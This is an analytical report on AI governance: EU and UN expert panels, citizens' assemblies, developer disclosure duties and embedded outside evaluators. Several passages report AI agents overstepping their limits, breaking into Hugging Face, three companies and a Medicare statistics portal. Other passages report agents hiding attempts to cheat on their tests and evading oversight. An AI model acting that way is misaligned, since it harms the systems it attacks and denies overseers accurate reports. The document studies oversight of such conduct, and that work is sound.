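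Other questions concerned incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. During security tests, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and Anthropic's models had hacked three companies. Both developers told the Commission before they told the public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the Commission had received incident reports but still lacked full information. It had sometimes learned of incidents from the press, and the companies sometimes seemed not to know what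 their agents were doing.

Accounts differ on whether a formal investigation has begun. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cited a Euronews report in October that the AI Office was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* added that Virkkunen had confirmed this at a summit in Dublin. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said in November that requests for information always come first and that opening investigations was also possible. The October reports may have used "investigation" to mean the requests for information. None of these accounts mentions a recall or a fine.

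There is also a legal dispute about whether the Act covers models still in testing. Some lawyers say it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. The panel can advise on whether a model escaped and what it did. If a company challenges the Commission's interpretation, a court will have to decide what the law covers.

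### Has expert advice changed a decision?

The best evidence that the EU panel has influenced a decision comes from Punto Informatico. It reports that the AI Office followed the panel's advice when it requested information about safety, outside testing and monitoring. But the August requests covered the same subjects, and the panel didn't hold its special meeting on loss of control until 9 October. The panel could have given its advice earlier, since the Commission had appointed it in June, but the article gives no details.

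The questions sent in November match the subject of the October meeting more closely, but the incidents alone gave the AI Office good reason to ask them. There is no clear public case of the Commission rejecting the panel's advice either. Outsiders would have to see the advice to recognise one, and the Commission can withhold any part that would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests.

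The panel is also only one of the Commission's sources of expertise. In March, The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had hired outside specialists, including METR, to help it spot signs that models might evade human oversight. Expert views reflected in a decision could therefore have come from these contractors or the AI Office's own staff rather than the panel.

Some considerations lie outside the panel's expertise. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, US President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". AI experts can estimate the danger from a model, but an accountable authority has to decide whether avoiding it is worth a trade dispute. That authority might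 also use diplomacy as an excuse for delay. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

The UN panel is less directly connected to decisions. It presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups take part, and more than 1,500 written submissions were made during the preparations, according to the United Nations (2026). Finlay hopes the Dialogue will use the panel's evidence to guide policymakers. But it lasts at most two days a year and can't make or enforce rules. Its main product is a summary by its two chairs, which governments can ignore.

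In September the UN panel published a short brief on the Hugging Face incident. On the same day, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, publicly supported the brief, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The timing doesn't show that the brief influenced the declaration, since diplomats usually negotiate such texts in advance. The brief may have more effect on what governments do next, but none has yet announced a rule based on it.

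### Can the panels keep up?

The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but the evidence may arrive too late to be useful. The panel's first report cites research showing that, for some kinds of software work, the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continued, systems would be able to complete tasks about three to eight times as long by the next annual report.

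The panel produced its preliminary report only four months after its first meeting, but it doesn't expect to publish a comprehensive one until 2027. Between reports, it plans to publish regular updates and short briefs. The September brief explained how around 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and how some had concealed attempts to cheat on their tests. It came out about two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident.

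Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its makers didn't intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that let it do so. The general lesson Bengio drew from these events was that all three had now come together in a real system. Two months is quick for a panel of 40 scientists who must agree on a text, but it was far too slow to help anyone contain the attack. The lesson could still shape rules for future tests.

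The same problem affected enforcement in Europe. When the OpenAI incident became public, the Commission could not yet fine developers of general-purpose models. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained that Europe had responded with "silence". Commission officials replied that they were in contact with the companies and would consider more formal steps once they knew more. The EU also added 38 people to the AI Office's staff.

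More staff and faster panels would help, but they can't assess an incident that nobody has reported. Virkkunen has said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, which suggests that timely monitoring by developers may matter more than shortening the AI Office's two-week deadline.

### A panel inside government

Expert advice can also help a government oversee its own use of AI. The UK's Government Digital Service, which runs many of the government's online services, has a Responsible AI Advisory Panel that first met in March 2026. The government planned for the panel to draw on public-sector workers, including frontline staff, and on industry, academia and civil society. Tennison (2026), who chairs the panel, describes its early work in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*.

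The panel is a pilot. It has identified teams building AI services, ministers, and the Government Digital Service's own AI staff as groups it could usefully advise. It has already commented on a project to use AI in delivering public services and on plans for AI tutors. It also found that public bodies often have no set of well-answered questions for testing a chatbot's answers. A team can act on such advice while still designing a service, which is much cheaper than correcting a finished one.

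Tennison writes that the panel is "not a governance body" and can't certify that public bodies are using AI responsibly. Its members lack deep expertise on some of the subjects and can't represent everyone the services affect. A department that has consulted the panel therefore can't claim that the panel approved its system. The panel will publish an independent report at the end of its first term. If the report records which advice the project teams accepted and which they rejected, it will be better evidence of influence than either of the larger panels has yet produced.

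## What can a citizen body decide about AI?

The EU and UN panels can estimate how dangerous an AI system is, but their members have no special standing to decide how much danger everyone else should accept. Polls are the cheapest way to ask the public, but their results vary a lot. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls, each worded differently, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Most respondents also have little time to think about the drawbacks of a slower pace.

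A citizens' assembly asks far fewer people but gives them days or months to study the subject first. Organisers usually call a small one a citizens' jury.

### How an assembly works

Organisers typically start by inviting thousands of people at random. They then draw a group by lot from those who accept, adjusting the draw so that the group matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. The members read briefing papers, question experts and discuss the subject in small groups, with a facilitator who makes sure everyone can speak. They then write recommendations. Ideally, the authority that convened them replies in public, saying what it will adopt and why it rejects the rest.

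The lottery stops officials from filling the seats with allies, but people can still decline. Suppose half a country is worried about AI, and 4% of worried people accept an invitation, compared with 2% of everyone else. Two-thirds of the volunteers will then be worried, and balancing the group by age and education may barely change that. The organisers could also balance it by attitude to AI, but they would need to know how many people are worried, and Hendrix's polls show how hard that is to measure.

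Small groups can also leave out a minority by chance. If a minority makes up a tenth of the population, a random draw of 100 people will almost always include some of its members. A draw of 20 will include none of them 12% of the time, and a draw of 9 will include none 39% of the time. Organisers can reserve seats for a minority, but only if they think to do so.

They also choose the question, the experts and the facilitators, which gives them a lot of influence over the result even if the lottery is fair.

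### A jury on electricity in Brussels

In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) criticise their own jury and give the clearest account of this influence. The jury of Brussels residents considered a hypothetical AI system that would decide which homes get electricity during a brownout, when there isn't enough for everyone. Earlier juries had discussed broader subjects, such as biometrics, or whether accuracy matters more than being able to explain an AI system's decisions. The researchers knew of very few others, if any, that had considered a specific AI technology still in development.

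An outside organisation recruited the jurors through online and street campaigns. About 100 people volunteered, and an algorithm selected 20 to reflect the city's population. The jury met for three eight-hour sessions at weekends. The jurors were paid, but only 14 came to the first session, 12 to the second and 9 to the last.

The jurors spent about a third of their time learning about the subject. They also wrote short stories about a future with the system, illustrated them with an AI image generator, and debated which of two imaginary households should get electricity first. They ended with seven principles. The system must guarantee everyone's basic needs, redistribute electricity in favour of disadvantaged people, and never cut off a home without checking its situation. It must exclude data that would lead to discrimination, and collect as little data as it can. People must be able to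 audit its algorithms in plain language, and it must take users' objections into account.

These principles can conflict. To protect a home with a dialysis machine, for example, the system would have to know about the machine, but the jurors also wanted it to collect as little data as possible. Someone would still have to decide which principle should take priority.

The researchers told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should allocate electricity at all, because their project was about AI. One juror noticed and complained that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary". The two expert witnesses were a computer scientist and a legal scholar. The researchers could have invited members of local energy-sharing groups but didn't, partly for practical reasons and partly because of their assumptions about who counts as an expert. They therefore chose the relevant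 fields before the jurors arrived, whereas Ober's scheme would leave that choice to the deciding body.

Nobody could put the principles into practice, because the system had no data, algorithm or plan for its use. Jurors kept asking how it would work, and the researchers couldn't tell them. Pop Stefanija and Heyman had hoped to improve on the abstract principles that experts usually write, but they admit that the final list looked much like them. A jury could examine a nearly finished system in more detail, but the developer would have more to lose by changing it.

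### Scam adverts in Taiwan

An assembly in Taiwan had a narrower question and apparently much more influence. In 2024, fraudsters were using deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people) in online adverts. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's founding minister of digital affairs, who helped to convene the assembly, says that the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do, and that thousands of people volunteered. The organisers chose a group of 447 that matched the population, and they met online in groups of about ten.

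All nine other people in a group had to accept an idea before it could go further. This rule strongly favours consensus. If nobody changed their mind, an idea that 90% of people accept would get through about 17 of 44 groups, but an idea that 60% accept would probably not get through any.

An AI model then combined the groups' proposals into a single package. According to Tang, 85% of the members agreed with the package and the rest said they could live with it. Several parties in the legislature supported it, and adverts impersonating people fell by 94% within a year.

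These figures come from someone who helped to run the process, and they don't show how much of the fall was due to the assembly. The legislature might have acted without it, since the problem was already widely known. Scam adverts are also an easy subject for consensus because hardly anyone gains from them except the scammers and those who sell the advertising. In the release case, many people would benefit from the model.

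Canada has held assemblies on the wider subject of digital platforms and free expression. They recommended a regulator for digital services, an ombudsperson's office and more transparency about decisions made by algorithms, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*.

### Before, during and after an emergency

Overseeing AI involves at least four tasks: stating what society values and how much risk it will accept, working out what happened when something goes wrong, choosing an emergency response, and judging afterwards whether institutions acted properly. Assemblies are well suited to stating values and reviewing institutions, but not to diagnosing incidents or responding to them.

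In the release case, the regulator's board disagreed about how bad a harmful release is compared with a needless delay. An assembly could have considered this question in advance, after hearing from nurses, patients and people who need the new software. It would then need a way to combine its members' answers. Suppose three members say that a harmful release is 4, 9 and 99 times as bad as a needless delay. If each decided alone, they would hold a model back when the chance of serious misuse was above 20%, 10% and 1% respectively.

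| How the assembly combines the answers | Resulting threshold |
|---|---|
| Average the ratios (4, 9, 99), then find the threshold | 2.6% |
| Average the thresholds (20%, 10%, 1%) | 10.3% |
| Take the median of either | 10% |

The median gives the same threshold either way, so nobody could change the result by choosing which set of numbers to combine.

An assembly would be much less useful for diagnosing an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators had to make sense of tens of thousands of messages between AI agents and understand how the agents had broken in. A group that meets at weekends would take too long to learn this, and some of what it learned could help other attackers.

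The members also couldn't meet in the ninety minutes that US officials reportedly gave Anthropic to take down two models. However, an assembly could recommend limits in advance for officials who have to act that quickly. It might say which officials can order a takedown, what evidence they need, and how soon they must publish their reasons. It could also recommend that an order expire after two weeks unless the legislature renews it.

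Tang (2026) compares commitments of this kind to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast before sailing past the sirens. Tang's example is a government that promises never to censor everything online, even if a popular vote demands it. Such promises protect people from a frightened public as well as from ambitious officials.

After an emergency, an assembly could ask whether the officials kept to the limits. Hindsight would bias its members, because a takedown looks wiser if an attack followed than if nothing happened. Members could reduce this bias by first studying only what the officials knew at the time and writing down what they themselves would have done. They would also then be judging the officials by how carefully they decided, which is how Brennan judges a jury.

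### What if the evidence is secret?

An assembly that states values in advance needs little secret information. Members can judge how bad it would be for a hospital to close for a week without knowing how an attacker would force it to close.

A review is harder because officials may say that the evidence behind their decision is too dangerous to share. The assembly could choose an independent expert to read the secret file and answer its questions, or a few members could get security clearance and report to the others. Either way, most members would have to trust someone else's account, as most of the EU panel would when only three of its members had seen a developer's documents. Officials under review shouldn't decide what the reviewers may see, so a judge might have to settle disputes about access.

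Information that is dangerous to disclose sometimes becomes safer with time. Once hospitals have fixed a software flaw, officials can describe it fairly safely, so an assembly could study the full evidence a year later, but instructions for making a biological weapon would still be dangerous.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Some proposals would give citizens a part in decisions that no country can make alone. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that a global citizens' assembly could help slow development of the most capable models. They wrote it after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September 2026 that the industry should control its pace.

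Landemore and Tang think this agreement won't be enough because companies and countries are in two linked races. Companies fear falling behind one another, and the US and China each fear that restraint would give the other an advantage. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules, so ending that race would remove the best excuse for companies to race one another.

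They compare both races to a stag hunt, a parable from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag and eat for days, but only if everyone takes part. Each could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. Every hunter prefers the stag, so each leaves only if they expect the others to. The stag stands for developing AI slowly enough to make it safe, and the hare stands for racing ahead alone.

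The following table gives invented payoffs for one of two companies.

| | The other company slows down | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| This company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| This company races | 3 | 3 |

If the other company slows down with probability *q*, slowing down has an expected payoff of 4*q*, while racing always gives 3, so this company should slow down if *q* is above 75%. Trust is harder to establish with more companies. If each of five rivals independently has a 90% chance of slowing down, the chance that all five do is only 59%.

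Landemore and Tang conclude that, to slow down, the companies and governments need assurance about one another rather than a world government to force them. That assurance requires verification and a witness that all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access to their systems, but evaluators engaged by the companies, using the companies' own risk thresholds, can't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore want an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

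Landemore and Tang's argument depends on a shared slowdown being worth more than a lead. Suppose a company that races while the other slows down gets 5 instead of 3. Racing then has an expected payoff of 3 + 2*q*, which is more than the 4*q* from slowing down, however likely the other company is to slow down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance alone can't solve it. President Trump seems to see the race with China this way. Hendrix quotes him saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Landemore and Tang reply in effect that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Whether they are right depends partly on how dangerous advanced AI is, which experts dispute.

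The members of a global assembly couldn't check whether a company had slowed down. They would rely on evaluators, but they could help decide which risks to test for and how much risk was too much. An assembly of 100 people drawn in proportion to the world's population would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and 4 from the US. The US government has already objected to how the UN chose its expert panel and might well object to these numbers. Members from authoritarian countries might also be afraid to contradict their governments, though a secret ballot would help.

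### How could the world hold such an assembly?

Landemore had set out a plan for a global process a few weeks earlier, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. It has three stages, because she thinks there may not be time to begin with the best method:

- AI chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do and what it should never do. This could produce a draft set of principles within months, with separate results for each region.
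- People would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators.
- Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their results to a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the draft.

The last stage resembles an earlier proposal in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023). Landemore thinks the UN would be the natural convener, partly because it could keep a process begun on technology companies' platforms from coming under the companies' control.

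No court could enforce the resulting principles. Landemore expects them to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which campaigners and other states can still appeal to. If the race is a stag hunt, the principles could help even without enforcement. In the example above, raising *q* from 60% to 80% would make slowing down the better choice with the same payoffs, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would not change which choice is better.

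Landemore admits that the first stage would reach an unrepresentative part of humanity. She also cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 AI models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average person's. A model that summarises people's answers might skew the summary towards its own values. Landemore replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of discarding them.

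The Citizens' Track on AI, a network of organisations, is already trying to connect local assemblies with international decisions. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. The network warns in its white paper, quoted in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, that AI governance will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash unless the people affected can help shape it. The network launched the paper in July 2026, around the time of the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva, and published recommendations for the next Dialogue later that month. In September it held workshops on a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies.

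There are cheaper designs than a new worldwide assembly. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) suggests that partners could hold local discussions using a common framework and combine the findings in a global report. Another option is to pay existing assemblies to take up AI, for example by asking a standing climate assembly about its environmental effects. A Global Citizens' Assembly was also being set up in 2025, with climate as its first subject, according to Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*

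### A council to choose AI constitutions

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, proposes a national scheme that relies on government contracts rather than international norms. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would select three "constitutions", the documents in which developers set out the values and rules that should guide a model's behaviour. The federal government would buy only models that follow one of the three.

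Members would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI based on materials compiled by government and industry experts. They would choose from existing drafts rather than write their own. AI companies, universities and research groups could submit drafts, as could any member of the public who collected at least 100,000 signatures online.

CAISI, the government's AI standards centre, would check the drafts for missing parts and undue risks and test how models trained on them behave, but it would have no vote. If AI advanced enough to make a constitution inadequate, CAISI could reconvene the council and suggest amendments. Each new council could keep, amend or replace the constitutions the previous one chose.

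Developers could ignore the council if they were willing to give up federal contracts, but Frazier expects few to do so. He also expects large companies and other customers to prefer models that meet the same standard, which would extend the council's influence without a law binding every developer.

Choosing among finished drafts is manageable for people new to AI, and the long briefing gives them more preparation than the Brussels jurors had. But whoever controls the drafts and the briefing has considerable power. A company can pay lawyers to write a polished constitution, while a patients' group would have to find 100,000 supporters. CAISI would probably play a central part in vetting both the drafts and the briefing, so the council might never hear about a danger that CAISI overlooked.

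The voting rule would matter too. If every member voted for three constitutions, 51 members who agreed could choose all three. If every member had only one vote, any 26 who agreed could be sure of choosing one. The second rule would protect minorities better, but members could then approve a constitution that most of them disliked.

A company would probably choose whichever of the three was closest to what it already did. If the council had picked the company's own draft, the rule might change nothing for that company. The council also couldn't decide the release case, because a constitution covers how a model should behave, not whether a developer should release a model whose safeguards attackers might get past.

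The two-year term could also be a problem. At the pace the UN panel reported for some software work, AI systems would be able to complete tasks about 11 to 64 times as long at the end of a term as at the start. CAISI's power to reconvene the council is therefore important, but it would be safer if the members could also reconvene it themselves.

### Must everyone else defer to the assembly?

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that giving an assembly the power to decide would require all other citizens to defer to it blindly, because they haven't heard the evidence or taken part in the discussion and can't vote the members out.

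Defenders of citizen bodies often answer that the members are people like everyone else. Lafont points out that the members change their views as they learn, so by the end they may no longer think as the public does. Someone who opposes the body's recommendation can't assume that the same evidence would have changed her mind, because the members most like her might have been in the minority.

The objection is weaker if the assembly only advises. In the release case, its view of how bad a hospital closure is would bind the regulator only after parliament had adopted it, and voters could remove the politicians responsible. Citizens could also read the evidence and the minority's reasons. Lafont herself thinks assemblies can be valuable when they start a public debate or challenge a policy, instead of replacing the public's judgement. Tang told a co-founder of OpenAI, in a conversation published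 by Taiwan's digital ministry, moda, that global deliberation needs several methods at once and that randomly selected assemblies are only one of them.

Lafont's objection applies more strongly to Frazier's council than to Landemore's global assembly, because the council's choices would directly affect which models the government could buy. A vote in Congress on the three constitutions would help answer the objection, but it would also let the companies lobby against them.

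### Will officials listen?

If an assembly only advises, officials can ignore its recommendations. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the French climate convention's proposals "without filter", but he rejected some and the government weakened others. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's collection warns that online participation can also attract a lot of activity without giving people real influence.

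Tang argues that officials should commit in advance to an "engagement contract" that tells participants exactly how their ideas will be used. A promise to adopt every recommendation would be open to Lafont's objection, but a government could promise that parliament will vote on each one by a fixed date. This would leave the decision with elected politicians but make it harder for them to ignore a report.

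Assemblies also take a lot of time and money. Pop Stefanija and Heyman say that a jury needs at least three to five days of six to eight hours each. For 100 members, five eight-hour days come to 4,000 hours, before counting the work of staff and experts. That would be hard to justify for every new model, but a regulator could use one assembly's view of acceptable risk for many releases. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that AI tools might allow many more people to take part than the tens or hundreds in a typical assembly, though a biased summary from such a tool would then affect more people's answers.

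AI may advance faster than an assembly can deliberate. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, replies that deliberation may slow decisions down just enough to make them legitimate and safe. That works only if a public authority can delay a model's release while the assembly meets, because otherwise the company may release it before the assembly finishes.

### Can deliberation replace politics?

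Some political scientists doubt that citizens' assemblies can fix what is wrong with democracy. They argue that people form their political views mostly as members of groups, and that parties, unions and movements do more than add up opinions. These groups bargain with rivals they will meet again, and the losers accept a result because they may win next time. An assembly disbands when its work is done, so there may be nobody left to defend its recommendations.

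David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes the debate over a new algorithm for allocating donated kidneys in the US. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate early on, but they had to include patients and donors' families. The participants had conflicting interests but had to keep dealing with one another, and it took them a decade to reach a compromise that most could accept.

AI oversight could use the same kind of long-term bargaining, but some of the people most at risk would be missing from it. Kidney patients can organise because they know who they are, but the people a future cyberattack will harm don't know that yet. Choosing members by lottery at least gives seats to people who belong to no organised group.

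An assembly could bring new people and concerns into the debate, but parties and associations would still have to fight for its recommendations. Landemore gives the example of women, whom early constitutions excluded. They won the vote through movements that campaigned for decades.

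## How does the developers' role differ from a citizen body's?

An assembly that discusses AI needs to know how the models behave, and often only the company that built them can provide that information. That company will also have to obey any rules that result. Developers and citizen bodies should both be heard, but for different reasons, which justify giving them different powers.

| | Developer | Citizen body |
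|---|---|---|
| Source of standing | It built the model, and the decision will bind it | A lottery designed to make it resemble the population |
| Knowledge | Training records, test results, incidents and unreleased models | Daily life in the places a model will affect; technical matters only from experts |
| Interest in the outcome | Sales, investors and its lead over rivals, but also avoiding a disaster | No product to defend; members live with the result |
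| Duties | Disclose the evidence, answer questions, obey the decision | Hear the evidence, deliberate, publish reasons |
| Proper powers | Give evidence, propose safeguards, object, appeal | Question developers, recommend values and limits, review past decisions |

A developer's position resembles that of a party to a court case. It may lose a great deal from the decision, so it should be able to see the evidence against its model, respond to that evidence and appeal, but it should not help make the decision.

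A citizen body speaks for the people a release would affect, but its members can have interests of their own. One may own shares in an AI company and another may fear losing her job to a model, so organisers should ask both members and experts about their interests.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that a minister later released to parliament.

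| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 15 September | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

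For the first 83 days, OpenAI alone decided what to disclose and when. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon also said OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary disclosures and would support a mandatory one.

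A law requiring notice within three days of discovery would have removed most of the 29-day delay after 12 August. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that. OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed old training incidents after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A law that requires developers to disclose breaches should therefore also require them to monitor for breaches.

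OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and Kwon said this allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Reviewing the older records is much harder. Information Age puts the cost of that review at more than $500,000 a day, which a smaller developer might not be able to afford.

OpenAI's warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. In the meantime, a Services Australia official wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". Such an agreement would have let the company and the agency protect each other from embarrassment. The documents came out because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. If developers had to report only to the agency concerned, the public might still hear nothing, so parliament or a citizen body needs a way to see the record afterwards.

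### Should developers have a vote?

One reason to give developers a share in decisions is that they can catch factual errors. In the release case, the regulator might restrict the model to vetted users without realising that the developer's software can't tell a vetted user from someone who has stolen her password. An engineer involved in the decision could point this out before the rule took effect. Developers can also act quickly, because they control the systems their models run on. And they know what a rule would cost to follow, so rules they help to write are more likely to be workable.

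Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, propose seating industry beside elected representatives. They think AI governance gives technical experts too much weight and everyone else only symbolic consultation. Their scheme has seven groups: technical practitioners, academic researchers, democratic representatives, civil society organisations, industry, affected communities and international partners. For low-risk uses of AI, the public would submit comments and attend hearings. Medium-risk uses would go to citizen panels and workshops. For high-risk uses, the groups would make binding decisions together, with veto rights and an appeals process.

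A developer can already decline to release its own model, so a formal veto would matter mainly as a way to block restrictions. If a model goes on sale unless all seven groups agree to restrict it, the developer can block any restriction. If the model stays off the market unless all seven agree to release it, the developer's veto gives it no new power, but each of the other six groups can stop a release. Even good plans would then often fail. If each group independently accepts a good plan 90% of the time, all seven accept it only 48% of the time.

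Sahoo and Chhawacharia acknowledge that their scheme may overlook power imbalances and strategic manipulation, has few ways to compel a powerful company to comply, and lacks a clear method for deciding who legitimately represents a community. They would have independent statutory bodies carry out audits to prevent capture. An audit could expose a bad bargain, but the developer would still have its veto.

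A developer can also mislead the other groups without saying anything false. Suppose a dangerous model looks safe in 30% of tests and a safe model looks safe in 90%. If the regulator orders one test and the model looks safe, the odds that it is safe triple. If the developer instead runs five independent tests and reports only the best result, a dangerous model will look safe in at least one test 83% of the time, and a safe model almost always will. The same report then raises the odds that the model is safe by a factor of only about 1.2.

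Developers with a vote would also be judging their own case, as they already do under their voluntary safety policies. Anthropic set itself an early warning threshold for the risks of automating AI research, and in August 2026 it published a report on those risks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This disagreement shows why somebody other than the company should interpret the threshold, though it doesn't show that Anthropic was dishonest, since a threshold can be hard to interpret.

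The alternative is to treat the developer as a witness under a duty of disclosure. It would have to hand over all relevant tests, including the ones that went badly, so the regulator would still learn about the stolen passwords. It would face penalties for false or missing evidence. It would not vote, but it could suggest safeguards, correct mistakes in a draft decision and appeal against the final one.

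The witness model need not be slow either. The law could let a developer restrict a dangerous AI system at once and explain later, but require permission before it loosened a restriction. A less obvious drawback is that a company that must hand over every worrying result may run fewer tests, so the regulator would need to set a minimum list of tests and run some itself.

Taking away a developer's vote also doesn't remove the danger that it will capture the regulator. The Straits Times points out, for example, that Australia's government is considering new rules for AI companies while encouraging the same companies to invest in the country. A regulator under that kind of pressure can favour a developer that has no formal power.

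### Promises and outside evaluators

When companies have no legal duty, outsiders depend on what they promise. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This may have been a sensible response to competition, since a cautious company that falls behind has less influence over the technology. But the pledge had been meant for such moments of commercial pressure, and nobody outside the company could enforce it.

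Developers made new promises in September, after the summer's attacks by AI agents. Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same. At the end of the month, leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House that committed them to using external auditors or evaluators.

Evaluators have good reasons to want to work inside companies. Until recently, they often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Late tests also miss how a company uses models internally and whether its own monitoring works, and a model may behave differently if it recognises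 a test. Apollo was working to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the attack supports its point about timing.

METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before the company began giving it employee-like access in October, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted content.

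Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access and needs the company's approval to publish. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak.

### What redaction can hide

An earlier METR project gives some idea of how much redaction matters. From mid-August to late October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating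 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have read it differently, but they can't see it.

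Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. The first reason mainly protects the company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and the second concerns public safety. Outsiders can't tell which reason explains which redaction. A public authority that saw the full text could judge this for them and order the company to release any details that were only embarrassing.

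OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. METR can set its own priorities within one large training run. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers, who are the main audience for its findings, to monitor and correct training.

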